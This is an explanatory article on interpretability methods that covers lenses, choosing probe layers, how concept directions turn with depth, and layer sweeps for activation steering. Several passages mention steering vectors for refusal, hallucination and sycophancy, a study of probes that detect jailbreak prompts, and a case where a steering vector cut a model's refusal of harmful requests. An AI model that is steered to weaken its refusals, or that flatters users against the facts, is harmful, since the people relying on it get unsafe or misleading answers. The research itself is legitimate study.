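The prompts with an unstated middle step also seemed to work at first. But swapping the answer directly worked better than swapping the middle step, the opposite of what we would expect if the model used hidden intermediate steps. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, a model could get from one to the other without a separate step. Until someone tests harder questions on an open model, the best evidence for intermediate steps comes from Anthropic's own models.

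*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. The animal therefore appeared at a relative depth of about 0.62 with the J-lens and about 0.76 or later with the logit lens. The comparison uses a single prompt, and the article reports no swaps on Gemma. It is easy to repeat, though, because Anthropic has released its code and the interpretability site Neuronpedia has published ready-made lenses for dozens of open models.

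Nanda expects the lens to be more reliable for reading than for editing. A lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so ablating it removes only part of the concept. Steering hard enough to make up for this also amplifies the vector's error.

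## Choosing the layer for a probe

A probe can test for any property that has labelled examples, while a lens can only show concepts that match words in the vocabulary. However, a probe has to be trained on a particular layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio introduced the usual way to compare layers, which is to train a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer without changing the network. They note that this training problem is convex, so a probe can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. If the probe at layer 12 does better than the one at layer 20, the difference comes from the hidden states or the sample of examples, not an unlucky training run.

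### One probe per layer

A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Collect hidden states at every layer, always at the same token position.
2. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, and keep some topics out of the training set entirely.
3. At each layer, rescale every coordinate using the training set's mean and standard deviation, then fit a probe.
4. Pick the layer whose probe scores best on the validation set.
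5. Score that one probe on the test set and report this number.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used images from eight simulated towns for training, a ninth town for validation and a tenth for testing, so a probe could not score well by recognising a street. According to the paper, rescaling coordinates doesn't affect whether a linear boundary can separate two classes. But it does affect any probe trained with a penalty on large weights, because without rescaling the penalty favours coordinates with large values.

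It matters to hold out whole topics when testing a probe, because a probe can pass an ordinary held-out test while relying on cues that only work within the topics it was trained on. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, calculated a preference score for each of 6,000 tasks, and trained probes to predict the score from the hidden state at the end of the user's message. The predictions correlated at 0.867 with the scores of new tasks, and at 0.834 when the task's topic was missing from the training set. They then removed the probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe did almost as well on familiar topics, but its performance on unfamiliar ones collapsed.

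*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) keeps both passages of a matched pair together, either in the training set or in the held-out set. The passages are small edits of each other, so if they were separated, a probe could recognise the held-out passage as a near-copy of one it was trained on.

The validation score of the chosen layer is usually too high, because it is the best of many noisy scores. Suppose the probes at all 32 layers of a model each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the validation set has 100 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 32 scores would average about 88%. The errors are correlated because every probe is scored on the same examples, so the inflation is smaller. Scoring the chosen probe on a separate test set avoids the problem.

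The chosen layer is also uncertain. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) held out each of eight groups of prompts in turn and chose the layer again each time. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer was between 17 and 19 in seven of the eight rounds and 27 in the other. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it ranged from 27 to 45. If two papers report best layers a few layers apart, the difference may not be meaningful.

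### Control labels and other baselines

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise many labels. Suppose it learns to predict whether a named animal is dangerous, and the same animals appear in the training and test sentences. It could do this by recognising each animal and storing a label for it, even if the model doesn't represent danger.

Control labels measure how well a probe can do by memorising a label for each animal. Each animal gets a random label, which stays the same in every sentence about that animal, and another set of probes is trained on these labels. If the real probe reaches 95% at some layer and the control probe reaches 90%, this is weak evidence that the model represents danger there. The gap between the two is a better basis for choosing a layer than the real probe's accuracy alone. Control accuracy is likely to be high in early layers, where the hidden state still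 depends mostly on the token itself. Testing on animals left out of the training set also stops memorisation from raising accuracy, because nothing in the training data predicts a new animal's random label.

A simpler check is to shuffle the labels across all the training examples. Accuracy on new examples should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, the data split or the scoring probably contains a mistake.

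A probe for preference might only be detecting what a task is about. To measure how well the text alone predicts preferences, Gilg and colleagues trained a baseline probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model. Probes on Gemma and on Qwen-3.5-122B both predicted preferences better than this baseline.

When nearly every layer scores close to 100%, accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them, and performance on new topics or other conditions is a better guide. In a comparison by Henry with 400 training examples and at least 2,048 coordinates, logistic regression separated the held-out examples perfectly in 67% of cases.

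### How accuracy varies with depth

Probes for an image classifier's own labels should do best near the output, because the classifier's last layer is itself a linear classifier for those labels. A language model's last layer predicts tokens, so other properties may be easiest to read from earlier layers. Tenney and colleagues (2019) reported an early version of this pattern, which *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) summarises as surface features and syntax in shallow layers and meaning in deeper ones. *Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025) found that middle layers often work better than the last layer, which many researchers had used by default.

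Later results broadly agree, although how probe accuracy changes across layers depends on the property. In Gemma, which has 62 layers, probes could already partly predict preference at layer 2, with a correlation of about 0.6. Their accuracy levelled off between layers 26 and 35 (a relative depth of 0.42 to 0.56) and then declined slowly.

The best relative depth for a probe may not carry over to a larger model. *END* (2025) trained probes to separate useful context from noise and found that they worked best at around layers 10 to 15 in both Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, and Llama-3 70B, which has 80. The same relative depth in the larger model would be layers 25 to 38. Joshi and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension peaks close to the layer where a confident answer becomes readable. This peak could help narrow the search, but it is not specific to any one property.

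Probes at different layers can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how well they generalise. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them on negated ones. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. On ordinary statements, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, so these probes almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. Probes in the middle layers generalised well. The early probes may have failed because they detect whether words such as "Paris" and "France" go together, which stays the same when a negation reverses the truth of the sentence.

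Probes also tend to transfer better between languages beyond the earliest layers. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) studied probes that predict whether a model knows an answer. Switching language reduced accuracy most in the bottom layers, and even at the best layer accuracy fell from 89% to 79% when going from English to Khmer. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that probes for question difficulty transferred best between languages in early-to-middle layers, while the best layer within a single language came later. A layer chosen only for its accuracy in English may therefore be too deep for a probe that has to work in other languages.

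Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, measured how well a classifier generalises across conditions at different layers. They gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models a game in which each of four made-up words requires the answer "left" or "right". From time to time, all the correct answers switch without notice. A model that has learned this can answer the other words correctly after a single mistake. Zeng and Wang trained the classifier on trials with two of the words to identify which set of answers was in force, then tested it on trials with the other two.

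Classifiers could easily read word identity from the lower layers onwards, and they transferred between the two sets of answers with about 99% accuracy. Classifiers for the current set of answers generalised best in the highest of three blocks of layers, with 92% accuracy in sessions where the model adjusted after one mistake and 81% in the others. So an early layer may be enough to identify a word, but a later one is needed for a rule that the model has to infer.

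Zeng and Wang also trained models to represent the current rule in the same way across conditions. Applying this training to the higher layers raised accuracy on the first trial after the mistake by 21 percentage points, and applying it to the middle layers raised accuracy by 17 points. For the lower layers, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant. This suggests that the later layers matter for the task, but training changes the model, so it doesn't show where the original model uses the rule. Nobody has replicated this preprint's results.

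### Why the most accurate layer may not be the one the model uses

A probe can still find information after the model has finished using it, as with the count in the last layers of Huang and Chang's vision transformer.

Gilg and colleagues found something similar in Gemma, a much larger model. They showed it two tasks in one order, then replaced the hidden state at the end of the user's message with the one from a run with the order reversed. Doing this at any single layer up to 24 almost never changed which task the model chose. At layers 28 to 34 it changed the choice more than half the time, and from layer 35 the effect was close to zero again. But probes could still read preference from the same position well past layer 35. A probe at layer 45 could therefore be accurate while reading only information that the model no longer uses from that position.

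The patched state contains more than the preference score, including which of the two positions the model is about to pick, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the probe measures. Steering with a probe's direction on the tokens of the task descriptions worked best at layer 23, while probe accuracy peaked at layer 32.

Gilg and colleagues also ablated the probe's direction at several layers, including 23 and 32, and the model made the same choice in 98 to 99% of cases. Preference information in other directions may have been enough to preserve those choices. Ablating random directions changed more choices, 4 to 25%. This is surprising because a random direction usually contains little of any one concept, and the comparison is hard to interpret without an explanation.

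For monitoring a model, accuracy and generalisation are good reasons to choose a layer, even if the model no longer uses the information there.

### How far concept directions turn

A probe's direction is specific to the layer it came from. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry measured how much concept directions change with depth in 29 base models (models without chat training) with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The 17 concepts include negation, sentiment, deception and urgency. For nearly all of them, Henry used 250 pairs of passages written by language models. One passage in each pair expresses the concept, and the other is on the same topic but should not express it. The direction u(l) is the difference-in-means direction at layer l, computed from the last token of each passage.

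To find where a concept forms, Henry computes how well the two groups separate at each layer:

S(l) = distance between the two group means / typical spread within a group

The spread is the square root of the groups' average total variance. The curve of S often has several peaks. Henry divides the curve at the low points between peaks and calls each section a concept allocation zone. On average, a concept has 2.21 zones per model.

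The main measure is the absolute cosine, |u(start)·u(end)|, between the directions at the first and last layers of a zone, averaged over each concept's zones. Its mean over all 493 combinations of model and concept was 0.285. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B.

Each direction is estimated from a limited number of passages, so estimates would differ somewhat even if the direction never changed. To measure this, Henry split the pairs in half and computed the direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 across seven models. This suggests that most of the turn is real, but the check was only made at the layer where separation peaks and estimates are most reliable. A zone starts where separation is low, so its first direction is noisier. If noise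 were independent between layers, it could explain the 0.285 by itself only if two estimates at the first layer had a cosine of about 0.08.

Noise that strong is unlikely in most layers, but the way Henry defines the zones makes the result harder to interpret. The zones together cover the whole model, so every concept has a zone that starts at the first layer, where the last token's hidden state contains little about the rest of the passage. Of the 493 combinations, 113 have only one zone, so for those the comparison is essentially between the first and last layers. Wider zones also tend to have lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53), so different settings for finding zones would change the average even for the same models. The largest change between neighbouring layers depends much less on zone width, and on average corresponds to a cosine of 0.62.

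Henry says that a direction settles at the end of its zone. The evidence is the cosine between the direction there and the direction one layer later, which averaged 0.828 in the 598 zones that end before the last layer. That is an angle of about 34 degrees, a large turn in one layer for a settled direction. Henry didn't measure whether the direction then stays the same up to the output.

### Does waiting for the turn to finish give a better probe?

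Henry compared directions from the layer where separation between the two groups peaks with directions taken at the end of the zone and applied one layer later, or at the last layer if the zone ends there. Henry compared them by ablation rather than classification accuracy, removing each direction at the chosen layers and measuring how much separation remained at the model's last layer. The direction whose removal left less separation counted as the better probe.

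| What the later layer was compared with | Cases in which the later layer did better |
|---|---|
| the layer where separation peaks | 341 of 493 (69%) |
| a single control layer, matched in depth only to the shallowest zone | 361 of 382 (95%) |
| one control layer per zone, each at a similar depth | 263 of 493 (53%) |

The 53% result is indistinguishable from chance in a test across models (p = 0.456). So the advantage over the peak layer seems to come from ablating later, not from waiting for the direction to settle. A later ablation leaves fewer layers for the model to rebuild the concept before the final measurement. The 95% result came from an unfair comparison between ablating an average of 2.57 layers and ablating a single, usually shallower layer. The first version of the paper used a control of this kind to argue that settling helped.

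The fairer control isn't perfect either. In 453 of the 493 cases, at least one control layer was inside a zone because no suitable layer came after the zone. But a separate test of reading also found no clear benefit. In six models, classification AUROC differed by only 0.0055 between the later layer's direction and the peak layer's direction, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Henry also checked whether the advantage over the peak layer came from choosing and testing the layer on the same passages. Choosing it on half the pairs and testing it on the other half made almost no difference, with 112 wins out of 134 instead of 113. But the two halves led to the same layer only 55% of the time, so the exact layer seems to matter little.

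The study is a preprint by a single author, and the companion study that reports a similar success rate uses a subset of the same results, so it isn't a replication. The second version, from August 2026, withdraws several claims from the first, including that types of attention differ, that model size has an effect, and that the study's method is better than another method, which Henry had never tested. It also corrects the first version's description of how Henry chose the later layer, because the rule it gave wasn't in the code.

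Henry uses absolute cosines, so a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged, even though a probe would then get every answer backwards. Henry also estimates each layer's direction separately, so a low cosine between two layers could mean that the model has moved the concept to a new direction, or that it has added a stronger signal along a new direction and left the old one in place.

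### Running a probe at another layer

That distinction determines whether an old probe still works. Let w be a probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, from layer l. When it is applied to hidden states at layer m, the gap between the average scores of the two classes is

gap = D(m) × cos θ

Here D(m) is the distance between the class means at layer m, and θ is the angle between w and the difference-in-means direction at that layer. Accuracy depends on how large this gap is relative to the spread of scores within each class.

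Suppose the best direction at layer m separates the two class means by 4 standard deviations, which gives about 98% accuracy if the scores are normally distributed. An old probe that has a cosine of 0.285 with that direction, and the same spread of scores, would separate the means by only 1.14 standard deviations. Its accuracy would be about 72%, even with the best threshold.

But a low cosine doesn't always cause this loss. In the toy model, "plural" starts along (1, 0). If layer 11 adds (0, 3), the difference between plural and singular becomes (1, 3). Its cosine with the old direction is only 0.32, but D has grown from 1 to about 3.16, so the gap along (1, 0) is still 1. If the spread along (1, 0) hasn't changed either, the old probe is as accurate as before. If layer 11 instead adds (−1, 1), as in the original example, the old component disappears and the probe fails.

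When a probe is applied to a different layer, its constant b, which sets the threshold, can cause errors even if its direction still works. Hidden states change in length and average position with depth, so all the scores at the new layer may fall on the same side of the old threshold. AUROC and correlation don't depend on the threshold, so they can stay high even when this happens. Setting a new threshold takes a few labelled examples from the new layer.

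The cosine between two probes' weight vectors is also a poor guide. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the correlation between the predictions of probes w₁ and w₂ is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Probes with very different weights can still make similar predictions. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their predictions have a correlation of 0.83 because the coordinate on which they disagree varies much less than the other. Gilg and colleagues found something similar at layer 32 of Gemma when they asked the model to adopt different personas and trained a probe on each persona's preferences. The probes had an average cosine of just 0.09, but when applied to other personas, their predictions had an average correlation of about 0.44 with those personas' preferences.

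Gilg and colleagues also tested transfer by running preference probes from 20 layers of Gemma on hidden states from each of the others. Among layers from about 26 onwards, a probe worked nearly as well on another layer as on its own. Probes transferred poorly between early and late layers, where their weight vectors were nearly perpendicular. They describe the later direction as a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. However, probes from distant late layers had cosine similarities as low as about 0.5, so their similar predictions are better evidence of stability than their directions.

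*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) ran the same kind of test on older models, with probes for prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. Nonlinear probes transferred better than linear ones. Probes also transferred better to deeper layers than to shallower ones. Skip connections could explain this, because they carry a component forward but not back. But accuracy generally rose with depth in this study, so a probe might instead do better at a deeper layer because the classes are easier to separate there.

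Comparing the reused probe with a new one, trained at the target layer on the same examples, would help separate these explanations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* makes a similar comparison between models. It applies a base model's probe, including the original rescaling, to the same layer of a distilled model (one trained on another model's outputs), and compares it with a probe trained on the distilled model. The same comparison between layers would show how much accuracy is lost by reusing a probe, and whether it is worth converting the probe with a fitted map or training a new one.

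## Choosing the layer to steer

Steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3 8B towards conscientious answers at one layer at a time. Steering early layers had almost no effect and steering layer 15 helped, but steering some other layers made the model do worse. The layer where a probe is most accurate isn't necessarily the best one to steer. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues' preference vector steered best nine layers before the one where their probe was most accurate.

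Researchers usually find a good layer with a sweep. They extract a vector at every layer, add each one at the layer it came from (which makes it a native vector), and measure what changes.

### A layer sweep, step by step

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, a preprint that nobody has yet replicated, ran sweeps on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours included refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whatever the facts are. The vectors came from contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common recipe that takes the difference in means between pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the behaviour and one not. The procedure was:

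1. Split the examples into one set for building vectors, one for choosing settings and one for the final test.
2. Extract a native vector at every layer.
3. Add each vector at its own layer with a strength of +1, then −1. The score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, out of two options. Find the layer where the two scores differ most.
4. Take the nine layers around it and test eight non-zero strengths between −2 and 2 at each. Keep the layer with the largest sum of best increase and best decrease.
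5. At that layer, measure how each strength changes accuracy on three general tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense). Of the strengths that stay within a set limit on damage, keep the one that changes the behaviour most.
6. Fix the layer and strength, and measure behaviour and accuracy again on new questions.

For a model with 32 layers, steps 3 and 4 require testing at most 136 combinations of layer and strength. Testing every layer at all eight strengths would require 256.

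Raj's 109 different non-zero settings changed the behaviour score by an average of 0.125 on the examples used to choose them and 0.124 on new ones. The limits on damage held less reliably than these effects. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 24 of 56 cases (four models, seven behaviours, two directions) had a usable strength, and 9 of those passed both final tests. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed.

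Some of those failures are probably due to sampling error. A setting passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is within the limit. Suppose steering flips 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The standard error of the change is then about 0.6 points, so a harmless setting would fail a 1-point limit more than half the time.

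The three tests also missed some damage. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell by 10 points on average, although Raj used only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to written answers. When another language model rated written answers from 0 to 4, the sycophancy vector shifted scores as intended whether Raj added or subtracted it, but both adding and subtracting the hallucination vector raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. It is therefore worth checking written answers at the best few layers before choosing one.

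Raj chooses the layer before measuring any damage, which can rule out the best option. Suppose steering at layer 13 can change a behaviour by 0.20 but lowers accuracy by 4 points, and any weaker setting there changes the behaviour by less than 0.10. Steering at layer 16 can change it by 0.15 and lowers accuracy by 1 point. If the limit is a 2-point loss, layer 16 is the better choice, but Raj would never measure the damage there. Measuring damage at several good layers would avoid the problem but would take more runs.

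### Setting the strength at each layer

A vector of length 5 added at right angles to a hidden state of length 10 turns it by about 27 degrees. If the hidden state has length 100, the same vector turns it by only about 3 degrees. The angle θ satisfies

tan θ = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

The norm of hidden states tends to grow with depth, so a vector that is large enough to steer an early layer can be too small to steer a late one. A sweep that adds vectors of the same norm at every layer can therefore make a late layer look ineffective when it only needed a larger vector.

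Many sweeps instead add a fixed multiple of each native vector, which can bias the comparison between layers in either direction. Suppose the native vector has length 1 at layer 10, where hidden states have length 10, and length 15 at layer 25, where they have length 50. A strength of 1 then adds 10% of the hidden state's length at layer 10 and 30% at layer 25. If steering works better at layer 25, the reason may be that the added vector was three times as large relative to the hidden state.

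Raj defines a relative strength that makes layers comparable:

η = |α| m / r

Here r is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, and m is the length of the steering vector before multiplying by α. Raj first rescales the vectors for all seven behaviours to their average length at that layer. Setting α = ηr/m with a fixed η gives every layer the same relative strength. Raj reports η for the final settings, but chose the layers by testing the same values of α at every layer. The best depths below may therefore partly reflect differences in relative strength.

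Massive activations can inflate r, so the median is safer here too. If one token in 100 has a hidden state 1,000 times as long as the others, the mean is about 11 times the typical length. A steering vector intended to have a relative strength of 0.1 would then be slightly longer than a typical hidden state.

Equal relative strength still doesn't make layers fully comparable. Suppose all hidden states at one layer share an offset of length 10 and differ by vectors of length about 1. A relative strength of 0.1 then adds a vector about as long as the part that distinguishes one prompt from another. At a layer without an offset, the same relative strength adds a vector only about a tenth as long as that part. Vectors added early also pass through more layers, which may amplify or undo their effect.

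Another option is to compare layers at steering strengths that produce similar side effects. Raj used this kind of matching in a control experiment, adjusting the strength of random vectors until they changed next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the steering vector did. The random vectors had almost no effect on the target behaviour. The same adjustment could be used to find the layer where steering changes the target behaviour most for a given amount of change on unrelated prompts.

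### Best depths by model and task

These are the layers that Raj's sweeps selected across the seven behaviours:

| Model | Number of layers | Selected layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

Raj numbers layers from 0 and divides by the last index, which gives relative depths up to 0.02 lower than numbering from 1 and dividing by the number of layers. In the three 32-layer models, layer 13 was best in 15 of 21 cases. The best layer therefore depended more on the model than on the behaviour, and someone who used layer 13's relative depth in Llama to choose a layer in Qwen2.5 would steer five or more layers too early.

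Another of Raj's experiments suggests that the middle layers respond more strongly even at equal relative strength. Raj steered each behaviour at seven depths with η = 0.20 and measured the side effects on the other six behaviours. Averaged over the four models, the side effect was about 0.036 at a relative depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. The depth where steering worked best in three of the models is therefore also where a vector is most likely to change behaviours it wasn't meant to change.

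The best relative depth may not carry over between sizes of the same model family either. Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, towards conscientiousness at three layers at once. The average probability of the intended answer was 85% when they steered layers 33 to 35, but 52% when they steered layers 21 to 23. Layers 21 to 23 are close to the relative depth that worked best in Raj's tests of the 7B model. This comparison covers only one trait, and the two experiments differ in other ways.

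The best depth also depends on what the vector is for and how it was made. Steering the language of a model's answers reportedly depends most on the first and last layers, perhaps because these are closest to the input and output text. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that reasoning vectors trained separately at different layers worked about equally well, so a narrow band of good layers may be specific to difference-in-means vectors.

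Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, also report the best layer for each task, using three of the same models. They tried only three layers for each combination of task and model, and they used only the part of the CAA vector that lies along "flat" directions, where a small change to the vector has a small and fairly steady effect on the model's output. The table compares their results with Raj's for the two behaviours that both studied, though Azizi and colleagues steered against sycophancy.

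| Model | Refusal, full sweep | Refusal, best of three | Sycophancy, full sweep | Sycophancy, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 10 (from 10, 16, 20) | 16 | 14 (from 10, 14, 16) |
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 8 (from 8, 10, 12) | 13 | 19 (from 19, 20, 21) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 20 (from 10, 16, 20) | 18 | 14 (from 10, 14, 16) |

Much of the disagreement could come from which layers Azizi and colleagues tested. For sycophancy in Mistral, they tested no layers near 13. Even at the best layers in this table, the vector pushed 25 to 71% of inputs the wrong way. The best layer for toxicity was 10 in Qwen2.5, 20 in Llama and 21 in Mistral, and for positive sentiment it was 21, 16 and 15 respectively. These results are weak evidence about the best depth for any task, but they suggest that a layer that works for one task may not work for another.

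A sweep should also include negative strengths, because a native vector can have the wrong sign. Azizi and colleagues found this with the plain CAA vector at most layers in three of their four tasks. In Qwen2.5, adding a vector meant to increase refusal of harmful requests lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%. They built each vector from only 20 pairs, and vectors built from more pairs may have the wrong sign less often.

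### A different layer for each input

A sweep finds the layer that works best on average, but a different layer may work better for a particular prompt. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how much this matters in Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B. The paper used 13 sets of 1,000 two-choice questions about personality traits and risky AI behaviour. For each question and layer, it added the CAA vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. The slope is the question's steerability at that layer, meaning how far each unit of strength moves the model towards the intended answer.

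Using the layer with the steepest slope for each question, instead of one fixed layer per behaviour, raised average steerability by 55% in Llama 2 and 86% in Qwen1.5. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama 2, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen1.5, which has 40.

These are oracle gains, meaning they rely on information that isn't available when the model is in use. Finding the steepest layer for a question requires knowing the intended answer and then running the model at every layer, but someone who already knows the answer to a two-choice question doesn't need to steer the model towards it.

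As with probe accuracy, taking the best of many layers produces a gain even without a useful pattern. Suppose every layer has an average steerability of 1, and on each question steerability varies independently between layers with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best of 32 layers then averages about 1.6, a gain of roughly 60%, although no layer suits any type of question better than another. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the effect is smaller in practice. The model isn't random, and the gain is real for the exact wording tested, but nobody can predict the best layer if it changes with every rephrasing of the question.

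The practical gain depends on how well a predictor chooses layers for new questions. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to choose the layer from a text embedding of the prompt. Average steerability rose from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama 2 (19%) and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen1.5 (12%). These gains are about a third of the oracle gain in Llama 2 and a seventh in Qwen1.5. The predictor also helped on the newer Qwen3 32B, and when prompts included added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour.

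Some of this gain may come from stronger steering. The slope is measured per unit of α, but α multiplies vectors of different lengths at different layers. Choosing the steepest layer therefore favours layers with a large relative strength. The results for written answers also need checking, because the paper gives identical truthfulness scores for CAA in both models (0.715 with a fixed layer and 0.830 with the predictor), which looks like a copying error.

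### Choosing a layer without steering

Some methods avoid a sweep by ranking layers using only the hidden states collected to build the vectors. For pair i, let δᵢ be the hidden state for the answer that shows the behaviour minus the one for the answer that doesn't. The steering vector v is the average of all the δᵢ. Three scores are:

- Separability, B / (B + W), where B is the variance between the two groups of hidden states along v and W is the variance within them.
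- Consistency, the average cosine similarity between δᵢ and v. It is 1 if all the differences point the same way.
- Displacement spread, the total length of the shortest network of straight links that connects all the δᵢ when each is treated as a point. Nguyen and colleagues rescale each coordinate first, and call the method TopoSteer.

A 2025 method called LayerNavigator, by Sun and colleagues, adds separability and consistency.

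Choosing a layer by consistency can give a different result from choosing by spread. Suppose two examples have differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) at one layer and (1, 1) and (1, −1) at another. The average difference is (1, 0) at both layers. Consistency is 0.995 at the first layer and 0.71 at the second, so choosing by consistency would select the first. The spread is 0.2 at the first and 2 at the second, so TopoSteer would steer the second.

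It isn't obvious why a layer where examples disagree should be a better place to add their average. Nguyen and colleagues prove that separability and spread can rank layers in opposite orders, but this doesn't show which order is better for steering. The case for spread therefore rests on their experiments, which used six personality and attitude traits in five Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each trait, they built vectors from about 700 pairs and tested them on 100 other examples, steering one, two or three layers at a strength of 1. Averaging their results over the 15 combinations of model and number of layers gives the following probabilities of the intended answer:

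| Rule for choosing layers | All five models | Without Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| Separability alone | 77.1% | 81.6% |
| Random layers | 77.5% | 81.2% |
| LayerNavigator | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| Displacement spread | 78.9% | 83.1% |
| Displacement spread, each δᵢ scaled to length 1 | 81.5% | 82.8% |

Choosing layers by separability alone did worse than choosing them at random in 10 of the 15 combinations. This is consistent with the gap between how well a property can be read from a layer and how well steering works there. LayerNavigator did 1.7 points better than separability alone, so the consistency term seems to help.

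Displacement spread was no more reliable than LayerNavigator, doing better in seven combinations, worse in seven and equally well in one. The paper reports that TopoSteer won 10 of the 15 comparisons, but that count matches the version with differences scaled to length 1, not the main version. The scaled version's higher average comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5 3B. Scaling also removes the lengths of the differences, which were Nguyen and colleagues' main reason for measuring spread. The scaled version therefore measures only how much the directions disagree, which is roughly the opposite of consistency. Since both rules beat random layers on average, neither agreement nor disagreement between examples seems to be a dependable sign of a good layer.

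The format of the questions can distort all of these scores. The intended answer to each question is "Yes" or "No", so each difference contains the contrast between those two words as well as the behaviour:

δᵢ = ±t + bᵢ

Here bᵢ is the part due to the behaviour, and t is the representation of "Yes" minus that of "No". The sign of t is positive when "Yes" is the intended answer and negative when "No" is. With equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" examples, t cancels out of the steering vector but not out of the individual differences. Suppose bᵢ is (1, 0) for every example and t is (0, 3). Each difference then has a cosine of only 0.32 with the average. A layer can therefore get a low consistency score just because it represents the answer word strongly, even if bᵢ is the same for every example.

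Nguyen and colleagues removed the Yes/No direction before scoring the layers. For one trait, this left TopoSteer's five highest-ranked layers unchanged. The LayerNavigator and TopoSteer rankings agreed more for some traits and less for others, so the test doesn't show which ranking to trust.

### Steering several layers at once

Adding vectors at several layers also changes the total strength. If K vectors have the same length and an average cosine similarity of c with each other, their sum is longer than a single vector by a factor of

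√(K + K(K − 1)c)

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, found an average cosine of 0.65 between the steering vectors at the most effective middle layers of Llama 3 8B. Three equally long vectors with that cosine add up to a vector about 2.6 times as long as one of them, ignoring how the layers in between respond. Dividing each by √3, as they did in half their experiments, still leaves a sum about 1.5 times as long. A fair comparison of steering at three layers with steering at one should therefore also try the single layer at higher strengths.

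For each question, Nelwan and Wicaksono searched all 4,960 possible sets of three layers in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, two models with 32 layers each. Using the three layers that worked best individually came within about 2.6 percentage points of the full search for every trait. They attribute this to neighbouring layers having similar vectors, which makes those layers nearly interchangeable. Two layers were often enough. On questions where steering had room to help, a third of the best sets in Llama and 61% in Aya included one of the first three layers, where steering had almost no effect.

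This search requires knowing the intended answer, so Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a predictor to rank layers from an embedding of the question. The table shows how much steering three layers raised the probability of the intended answer, averaged over six traits. The averages exclude questions where the model already gave that answer at least 99% probability.

| How the three layers were chosen | Llama 3 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
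|---|---|---|
| Fixed, by LayerNavigator | 20.1 points | 0.6 points |
| Fixed, using the test answers | 24.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Predicted for each question | 30.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Best set for each question (oracle) | 32.5 points | 21.7 points |

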